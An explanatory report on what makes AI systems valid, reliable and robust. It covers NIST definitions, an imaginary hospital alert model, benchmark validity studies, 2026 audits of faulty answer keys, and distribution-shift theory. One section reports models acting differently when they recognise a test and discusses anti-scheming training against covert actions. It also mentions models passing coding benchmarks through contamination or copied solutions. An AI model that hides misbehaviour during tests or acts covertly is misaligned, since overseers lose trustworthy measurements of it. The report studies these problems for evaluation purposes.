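# Validity, reliability and generalisation beyond training conditions as criteria for trustworthy AI

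## What do "valid", "reliable" and "robust" mean for an AI system?

An AI system is valid for a particular use if there is evidence that it meets the requirements of that use. It is reliable if it keeps meeting them without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. It is robust, or generalises, if it maintains its performance when the data or setting differ from those in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats "valid and reliable" as the base for its other criteria for trustworthy AI.

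A hospital alert model processes each patient's vital signs and laboratory results every hour and alerts the nurses when the patient looks likely to deteriorate within twelve hours. (This model and all its figures below are imaginary.) Its seller might claim that it identifies the right patients early enough for someone to act, and that it will still do so in three years, after software updates and staff changes. The seller will also tell a small rural hospital that the model works there, although the developers built it with records from a large city hospital. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model can pass a careful trial in the hospital that supplied its data and go wrong a year later, when the laboratory buys new analysers. It can also run for years without a fault but be of little use because it flags only patients the nurses were already worried about.

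### Training, test and deployment

A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the rule inside such a model. Developers collect a training set of past records, say 20,000 hospital admissions, each labelled with what happened to the patient. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. A good score on these records is little evidence that the model will work on new ones, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back other records, say 2,000 admissions, as a test set and score the finished model on those.

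A test score is useful to a buyer only as a forecast of performance in deployment, and that forecast depends on the test cases and deployment cases coming from the same distribution. A distribution is a population of cases together with their relative frequencies. Let P be the distribution the training data came from, and Q the distribution of cases the model meets in use. If the test set is a random sample from P, it estimates the model's error rate on P, but patients are affected by the error rate on Q. The two rates are the same if P and Q are the same, but if P and Q differ, the test score alone gives no guarantee about the error rate on Q.

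More test data does not help with this. If the model classifies 90% of 2,000 test admissions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. With 200,000 admissions, the margin shrinks to about 0.13 points, but the result still estimates accuracy only for P.

Developers commonly shuffle all their records and split them at random, which ensures that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. No such procedure can ensure that cases in deployment will also come from that distribution. Shuffling also hides a difference in time, because the test patients come from the same years as the training patients, while all the patients the model is used on after deployment come later.

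Cases from the training distribution are in-distribution, and cases from a different one are out-of-distribution. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and a shift that develops over time after deployment is drift. A shift can be as ordinary as the rural hospital having fewer seriously ill patients. Suppose the alert model catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who do not, and that both rates stay the same there.

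| Per 1,000 patients | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89% | 90% |

Rural nurses get about six false alarms for each correct alert, and city nurses get about one, because the mix of patients differs. The model is the same, and so is the way illness shows in any one patient. The overall share of correct classifications is nevertheless slightly higher in the rural setting.

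### The definitions

NIST's definitions stand in section 3.1 of its AI Risk Management Framework. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released the document on January 26, 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising it. A notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) gives part of the background: the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.1 mentions none of these, so its definitions may well survive, though that is a guess. No revised version appears to have come out by late November 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI as last modified on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. (The page's own title follows an executive order that, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,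 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, has federal agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.)

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that contains section 3.1, takes its core definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO 9000:2015 defines **validation** as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A system can therefore be valid only for a particular use, and someone has to write down the requirements for that use first. The alert model, for example, might be required to catch at least 75% of deteriorating patients on adult wards four hours ahead, with no more than two false alarms per nurse per shift. Evidence that the model meets these requirements would not validate it for a children's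 ward, or for deciding who gets an intensive-care bed.

**Reliability** is an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a stated interval of time and under given conditions. NIST attributes this definition to "the same standard" as validation but cites a different one, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary whose entry derives from a 2015 IEC vocabulary. The slip is minor, but the origin matters because the definition suits physical equipment. According to its notes, the interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, if the units are stated, and the "given conditions" include maintenance and environmental conditions.

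Applying the ISO definition of reliability to a statistical model requires deciding what counts as a failure. A pump has failed when it stops, but the alert model normally misses one deteriorating patient in five, so if each miss counted as a failure, it would fail on its first day. Failure has to mean falling short of the written requirement, for example through an hour's outage or a month in which the catch rate drops below 75%. NIST describes reliability as a goal for "overall correctness" under expected use, which is looser than the ISO wording and leaves the developer or buyer to decide what counts as failure.

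**Accuracy** is the closeness of results to the true values, or to "the values accepted as being true". Much of medical AI relies on accepted values. No instrument records deterioration directly, so the developers may have used transfer to intensive care as the label. A patient who got worse but was not transferred because the unit was full would then count as having been fine. NIST asks developers to consider false positive and false negative rates. A single percentage is not enough because, as the table above shows, a model that never sent an alert would classify 98% of the rural patients correctly. NIST also wants accuracy measures to consider humans and AI working together (nurses who get six false alarms for each real one may stop looking) and test sets to represent the conditions of expected use. However, NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, acknowledges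 that collecting data which reflect everything a system will face is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

**Robustness**, which NIST also calls generalisability, is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC took this definition from an earlier AI vocabulary and replaced "any" with "a variety of". The change makes robustness attainable, because no system performs equally well in all circumstances, but it also means that calling the alert model robust tells a buyer little unless the seller lists the circumstances. A system's operating envelope is the list of users, inputs, tools and conditions that a performance claim covers.

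### Why "valid and reliable" is the base

In its diagram of the criteria for trustworthy AI, NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base for the others: safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because it relates to all the rest. In the caption, NIST calls validity and reliability "a necessary condition of trustworthiness".

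The agency offers little argument for this beyond the remark that an inaccurate system is undesirable even when it is secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent. Encrypting patients' records, explaining each alert and checking that the model treats men and women alike are worth the trouble only if the alerts are informative. If they are close to random, equal treatment means only that they are as uninformative for men as for women.

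NIST's choice of validity and reliability as the base is a claim about trust. The other properties do not logically depend on validity, since a useless model can keep records perfectly private. Validity is also not sufficient for trustworthiness. NIST counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this means that a privacy failure is as damaging as an accuracy failure, so the base is less special than NIST's diagram suggests. The ranking also seems to be NIST's own. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and list fifteen example characteristics alphabetically, including accuracy, reliability and robustness but not validity.

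Under the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, whoever makes the claim chooses the time interval. NIST also extends the interval to "the entire lifetime of the system". This addition matters more in practice, because a system is much less likely to get through a long interval without failure than a short one. If the alert model has a 99% chance of getting through any one month without failure, and the months are independent, its chance of getting through five years is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

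Months are unlikely to be independent or alike, since hospitals change their equipment, patients and practices. In the framework's summary, NIST warns that the data behind AI systems may change "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly". A seller therefore cannot fully prove a claim about a system's whole lifetime before the sale, and NIST accordingly describes ongoing testing or monitoring as the usual way to assess validity and reliability after deployment. In the playbook, NIST goes further and states that current AI systems are brittle and do not transfer well outside the training environment, so users will have to rely on local evaluations. NIST gives no figures to support this sweeping statement.

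### Where the words collide

Machine-learning researchers often use "generalise" more narrowly than NIST does. They mean that a model does well on unseen cases from the training distribution, which can be tested with the 2,000 held-back admissions. NIST means performance beyond the training conditions. The alert model can therefore generalise in the researchers' sense and still fail in the rural hospital.

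NIST also includes generalisation twice, as robustness and under accuracy, where it asks for evidence of "external validity". Robustness describes the system, while external validity describes how far a test result holds for people, places, times and tasks outside the test. The two can differ. If the model catches 80% of deteriorating patients in the city and 90% in the country, the city result does not hold in the country, but the model performs no worse there. A model that never sends an alert is perfectly robust on the ISO/IEC definition, because its catch rate is zero everywhere.

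NIST also extends robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated. For example, a doctor might start reading a low alert score as permission to send a patient home. No developer can test for every such use in advance. NIST asks that a system behave in ways that minimise potential harm in an unexpected setting. The alert model could do this by showing no score for a patient outside its operating envelope, such as a child.

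Many machine-learning papers use "robustness" for resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. NIST instead places these attacks under "secure and resilient", together with the poisoning of training data, and NIST (2026) gives attacks a separate draft taxonomy. There is a good statistical reason to treat attacks separately. If a new analyser reads potassium slightly high, it will disturb some share of cases, and testers can estimate that share from a sample of patients. An attacker who edits records to suppress an alert searches for the inputs on which the model fails, so a low failure rate among ordinary patients is weak evidence about the attacker's chances. The categories still overlap somewhat, because NIST relates resilience to robustness and says it covers both unexpected and adversarial use.

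NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, but does not elaborate. Suppose nurses at a city hospital order a lactate blood test mainly when a patient worries them. The order itself then predicts deterioration, and a model that uses it detects 84% of cases there. A rural hospital orders the test for every admission, so the order carries no information and the model detects only 62% of cases. The developers could remove this input and detect 80% of cases at the city hospital and 76% at the rural one, with the same number of false alarms. Which model is better depends on where it will be used, but the model that uses the test order would score higher on a test set from the city hospital alone.

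"Reliability" has at least one more meaning besides the engineers'. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives similar scores when repeated. The alert model could be perfectly reliable in this sense, returning the same score every time it processes the same record, and still miss half the patients it should catch. NIST uses the word in both senses, and its playbook refers to building a "valid, reliable measurement process". It is clearer to call the psychologists' property "measurement reliability" and keep "reliability" for the engineers' sense. Measurement reliability matters for AI because people produce the labels. If two doctors reviewing the same charts disagree about one patient in five, a model's measured accuracy depends partly on which doctor labelled the data. ISO/IEC record a further sense, from cybersecurity, of "consistent intended behaviour and results". A system can be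 consistently wrong, so consistency alone, meaning the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions, is weaker than any of these engineering senses.

Machine-learning developers use a "validation set", a batch of records, to choose between versions of a model before the final test. This is unrelated to validation in ISO's sense, so a seller who reports that a model "performed well in validation" may mean either.

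The more serious difference is with measurement theory, where validity is a property of an inference from a score. Construct validity concerns whether the score supports a particular claim about what the test measures. In the city hospital, the model that uses the lactate cue might give alerts early enough, and with few enough false alarms, to meet every written requirement and so pass validation in ISO's sense. The seller might then say that the model recognises the physiological signs of deterioration. The test score would not support that claim, because the model is partly detecting the nurses' worry.

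## Does a test score measure what it is said to measure?

The alert model's seller based two claims on one score, but the evidence supported only one of them. Developers of language models run the same risk more often. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, and people use the same model to answer questions, write code and summarise contracts. Nobody can write down the requirements for all of those uses, so researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and treat the scores as evidence of general abilities such as "reasoning".

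### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this kind of inference into four parts: a phenomenon that researchers want to know about, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. Its example is GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to read a short word problem and give the answer, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The claim is that a model with a high score can reason mathematically.

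In an invented problem of this type, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, and the model must work out how many are left. It gets one point for answering 18, which requires it to interpret the story, choose the right operations and calculate 4 × 12 − 30 correctly. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps, only some of which are reasoning. The developers of GSM8K knew that calculation would make the result harder to interpret, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would go further and let a model submit the expression for the scoring program to calculate.

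Scoring can also introduce errors. If the scoring program is written to read a bare number, it may mark "eighteen rolls" wrong, and the score then partly measures whether the model follows a format. Even with a perfect metric, people still have to justify the claim they draw from the score. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination (test questions turning up in training data) has probably raised scores over time. They are less comfortable with extending the result to "logical reasoning". This seems right, since a teacher would want evidence beyond good arithmetic before calling a child logical.

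### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as openness to experience directly. They distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

**Face validity** means that a test looks like a test of the right thing. GSM8K has it, since its questions are visibly about mathematics. This is weak evidence that the test measures mathematical ability, because it comes from looking at the questions and not at how models answer them.

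**Content validity** means that a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon being measured. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

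An average score can hide poor coverage. Suppose a biology benchmark has 800 questions on microbes, 100 on animals and 100 on plants, and a model gets 90% of the microbe questions right but only 50% of the rest. Its overall score is 82%, but the plain average of its three subject scores is 63%. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used 36 models to look for this problem in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responded to them, and measured how evenly its accuracy was spread over the groups. When they removed questions from over-represented groups, accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, but was fairly stable on another benchmark, BoolQ.

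Their measure of evenness runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on accuracy. If the three biology subjects were the groups, a model that was equally good at all of them would get only 0.58, even though its average accuracy would match its accuracy in each subject. A low value is a reason to look at the separate subject scores, which are easier to interpret.

**Predictive validity** means the score forecasts later performance. Suppose accountants give ten models a tax quiz and then have each prepare the same 200 tax returns. The quiz has predictive validity if the models with higher quiz scores make fewer mistakes on the returns. This kind of validity usually matters most to a buyer.

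A test has **convergent validity** if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same phenomenon, and **discriminant validity** if they correlate less with scores on tests of something else. Models that score above average on one mathematics benchmark should also score above average on another. But if scores on the first benchmark correlate just as strongly with scores on geography trivia, there is little reason to think it measures anything specifically mathematical.

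### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers address these issues. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language processing from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers that did not test language-model abilities, reported no benchmark results or needed formats such as audio, which left 522. Compared with human labels on 50 papers, this screening achieved an F1 score of 84% (F1 combines the share of suitable papers found with the share of selected papers that were suitable), so it probably removed some relevant papers. Human reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

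Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about the papers, with one main reviewer for each. They judged that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. Two teams can both measure it competently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one counts a refusal to discuss medicines as harmless and the other counts it as harmful.

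Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, such as an argument that the tasks resembled actual work. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little help in judging whether a two-point lead could be due to chance.

These percentages are themselves fairly rough measurements. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement was modest, averaging .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of .524 corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question and about 64% of the time on a question with four options. Reviewers can presumably agree more easily on whether a paper reports a statistical test than on whether a definition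 is contested, so the 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%.

The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is good evidence that academic designers often skipped these steps, but it cannot show whether they still do.

### Separating ability from size

Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity quantitatively if enough models have taken enough tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis by the review's second author, used the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. Each model had taken 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

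The starting point is a standard tool from psychology, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's 19 scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities. The table L shows how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error specific to a single test, for example from confusing instructions. A statistical program estimates L from the correlations between scores, because scores on tests that draw on the same ability rise and fall together.

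Factor analysis of test scores works reasonably well with people. Unlike people, language models have a known size (the number of adjustable values inside them), and larger models tend to do better on almost everything. When Kearns fitted the ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and that factor rose with model size. A researcher could easily take such a factor for general intelligence.

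Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the abilities and lets the abilities influence the scores, with room for error. It also rescales the scores to allow for guessing. If c is the chance of guessing correctly and B is the score, the rescaled score is, up to two constants for each test,

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

On a test with two options, c is 0.5. A score of 75% becomes 0, 95% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 3.9. The four points from 95% to 99% therefore count for almost as much as the twenty from 75% to 95%, which makes sense when scores are close to the maximum.

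With both changes in place, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for size, but other results in the thesis leave room for doubt. A version with rescaled scores but no information about size gave nearly the same figures (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors also still correlate with size, so their separation from it is incomplete at best.

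A better test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a puzzle set that was not used to estimate them. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to learn how they related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error on the rescaled scores was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that does not allow for measurement error and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

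The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If each method were equally likely to win each set, the new one would win 12 or more about 18% of the time. About 70% of its total advantage came from a single set, on which both methods did badly. It is therefore still unclear whether Kearns's way of estimating abilities is an improvement. All 19 sets share one format, so they are a weak test of whether the abilities carry over to real work.

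### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the marking is correct. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found that much of it was not.

Two of the three benchmarks test programming. In SWE-bench, each task is a real bug report from an open-source software project. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) abandons that set and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdraws the recommendation. The research group Epoch AI created the third benchmark, FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrections.

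| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 were faulty | At least six engineers per task; another team rechecked reported faults |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks, which an automatic filter had flagged | 200 broken tasks by one review, 249 by the other | AI agents with a researcher's final decision; separately, five engineers per task |
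| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% | An AI-assisted review by Epoch AI, with human review to follow |

The 59.4% covers only tasks that the auditors chose because a strong model had trouble with them, so it is not an error rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

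The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular solution. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

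If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the test's flaws may partly explain the apparent slowdown. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, which is better evidence of contamination than of skill. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes.

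The sample also excluded tasks that o3 always passed, which are the ones where a test might be too lenient. The SWE-bench Pro audit did check for lenient tests. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. If they were right, the top model passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain about 69 of those. For the rest, the model may have guessed what a strict test required, or the engineers may have been too severe. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

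Epoch AI originally reported that a second human review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The gap between 5% and 42% suggests that a quick second look misses most mistakes in research-level problems, which may take an expert days to check.

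Both organisations have a stake in the findings. OpenAI's models compete on all three benchmarks, and faults that reject correct answers make those models look worse than they are. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. But OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified and endorsed SWE-bench Pro, so both audits embarrassed it, and anyone can check examples such as `get_annotation`.

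### When the model can tell that it is a test

A test with a correct answer key and good coverage can still produce a misleading score if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply consciousness. The model only has to respond to cues such as an oddly tidy scenario or a conveniently placed temptation.

This matters most for safety tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 2% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. If it mistakes only 10% of its work in ordinary use for a test, the rate there is 1.81%, nearly four times as high. Running the test ten times as often would only give a more precise estimate of 0.48%.

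Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI encountered this problem in a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters for the task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a smaller model.

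That looks like a thirtyfold improvement, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The result is good evidence that the training changed behaviour in these evaluations. The 0.4% figure is not enough to determine how much of the change would carry over to ordinary use, which is a question of external validity.

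### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

People who use benchmarks can reasonably reply that they may not need to know exactly what a score measures, or even whether it is accurate, as long as better models get higher scores. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more.

FrontierMath offers some support for this reply. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections but the order of the models stayed broadly similar.

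A benchmark with faulty tasks can be relied on to rank models correctly only if the faults affect all models alike. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks are impossible to pass honestly, and that model A solves 80% of the sound tasks and model B 70%. Their overall scores are 64% and 56%, which is the right order. Now suppose B saw some of the solutions in training and passes half of the broken tasks. Its score rises to 66%, above A's. OpenAI's evidence of contamination suggests that this could have happened on SWE-bench Verified, at least among models with similar scores.

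A correct ranking also has to hold for the buyer's own task. Kearns's data allow a rough check because they include correlations between the rankings of the same models on different puzzle sets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two sets that both involve looking up details in a list, so either ranking could nearly replace the other, but only 0.11 between a set about sport and a set of puzzles about liars. Part of the average agreement comes from mixing small models with very large ones, and the average fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for size. A buyer choosing between two large models should therefore expect less help from a general ranking than the 0.64 suggests.

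Some decisions depend on how well a model performs, not just on how it ranks against others. The hospital required the alert model to catch 75% of deteriorating patients, but the best of five models may catch only 60%. Safety scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that misbehaves in 1% of all runs, whether or not it is being tested, would rank below the imaginary test-spotting model, which scored 0.48%, even though the first model would misbehave only about half as often in ordinary use.

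## Why does accuracy fall when conditions change?

A model's error rate is an average over cases. It can therefore change while the model stays the same, either because the mix of cases changes or because the right answers do. To separate these causes, statisticians treat each case as a pair: an input x, such as a patient's vital signs, and a correct answer y, such as whether the patient deteriorates. The training distribution P gives every pair a probability P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

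P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In the factorisation P(x)P(y | x), P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is the chance of each answer given that input. In P(y)P(x | y), P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is the chance of each input given that answer. The deployment distribution Q factors in the same way, and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes between P and Q.

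### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), some inputs become more or less common but P(y | x) stays the same. If a hospital opens a geriatric ward, the alert model gets data from more old patients, but a patient with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before.

Accuracy can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the model's error rate on each kind of case stays the same. The overall error rate is the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of cases. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. For example, if a model makes errors on 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 5% of the training distribution, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and its accuracy is 96.6%. If rare cases rise to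 50%, the error rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, and accuracy falls to 84%.

Training tends to leave models weak on rare cases because most algorithms minimise the average error. If rare cases make up 5% of the training data, cutting the error on them from 30% to 20% would lower the average error by only half a percentage point. A covariate shift can also raise accuracy. The same model would be 98% accurate if there were no rare cases.

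In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. The rural hospital with fewer seriously ill patients was an example. A test that detects 90% of ill patients (sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (specificity) is 90% accurate at any prevalence. But if prevalence among 1,000 patients falls from 20% to 2%, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 69% (180 of 260) to 16% (18 of 116).

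In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label. They tested it both there and on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% had that label. They set the alarm threshold separately for each hospital so that the model caught 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai 48% of its alarms were right, but at the NIH only 1.4% were. Most of this drop comes from the lower prevalence at the NIH (label shift). Even with its Mount Sinai error rates, only about 2% of the model's NIH alarms would have been right. But label shift alone cannot explain why the model correctly cleared only 17.5% of patients without pneumonia at the NIH, compared with 43.2% at Mount Sinai.

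When label shift is the only change, anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the odds of illness fall from 1/4 to 1/49, a factor of about twelve. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds fall by the same factor, so a patient whom the old model gave a 50% chance of illness now has a chance of about 7.5%.

In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes in ways that prevalence does not explain. For example, a new treatment might stop patients from getting worse after readings that used to predict decline. The definition of the answer can also differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues' labelling program for Mount Sinai counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser standard than the one used for the other hospitals, so the same film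 could be positive in one place and negative in another. A move between real hospitals probably involves all three shifts to some degree.

### Importance weighting

If only the input frequencies have changed, developers can estimate the error on Q from labelled cases drawn from P. They give each case the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so that an input twice as common in deployment counts double. Since P(x) × w(x) = Q(x), the weighted average over P equals the plain average over Q. Estimating the weights takes only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, which are usually cheap.

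In the example above, a test set of 2,000 cases would contain about 1,900 common ones with 38 errors and 100 rare ones with 30 errors. If rare cases rise to 50%, each rare case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and each common case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted errors are 20 + 300 = 320 out of 2,000, which gives the correct error rate of 16%. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that a mistake on a rare case counts more.

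Almost all of that estimate comes from 100 cases, however. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 380 instead of 2,000. If rare cases were 0.1% of the training distribution, the test set would contain about two of them, each with a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be 8. If the test set contained none, weighting could not correct for their absence. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a formal guarantee for classifiers trained with weights. The guarantee depends on the sample size, the classifier's complexity and the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

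That guarantee also assumes that P(y | x) is the same in both settings. If it differs, weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose nurses at the city hospital order the lactate test for 20% of patients, and 30% of those patients deteriorate. The rural hospital, as before, orders it for everyone. Weighting on whether the test was ordered gives city patients who had an order a weight of five and the others a weight of zero, so the estimated deterioration rate for rural patients is 30%. The true rate is 2%, so the unweighted city rate of 10% is closer.

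Large neural networks add another difficulty, because a network flexible enough to classify every training case correctly leaves no errors for the weights on those cases to multiply.

### What a guarantee would require

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what anyone can guarantee without assuming that the answers follow the same rule in both settings. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, they proved that

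error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

P is called the source and Q the target. An ordinary test set estimates the error on P. The other two terms depend on the family of classifiers, such as all linear rules, from which training picks h.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how differently the classifiers in the family can behave in the two settings. Any two of them disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and ½ d is the largest gap between those rates over all pairs. If two classifiers disagree about 1% of city patients and 15% of rural ones, ½ d is at least 14 percentage points. Counting disagreements requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and low accuracy suggests that the divergence is small.

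The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint classifier's errors on P and Q. The best joint classifier is the member of the family for which this sum is lowest.

The proof combines three inequalities. The error of h on Q is at most the best joint classifier's error on Q plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on Q. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on P. Their disagreement rate on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. The error of h on Q is therefore at most its error on P plus ½ d plus λ, the sum of the best joint classifier's errors on P and Q. For example, if h has an error of 3% on P, ½ d is 5 percentage points and λ is 4%, its error on Q is at most 12%.

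Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the target. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients, so d is zero, and a model has an error of 2% at the first. If the second hospital's labels follow the same rule, the model's error there is also 2%, and λ is at most 4%. If a clerical mistake has instead reversed every label at the second hospital, the model's error there is 98% and λ is 100%. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so nobody can distinguish the cases without the second hospital's labels.

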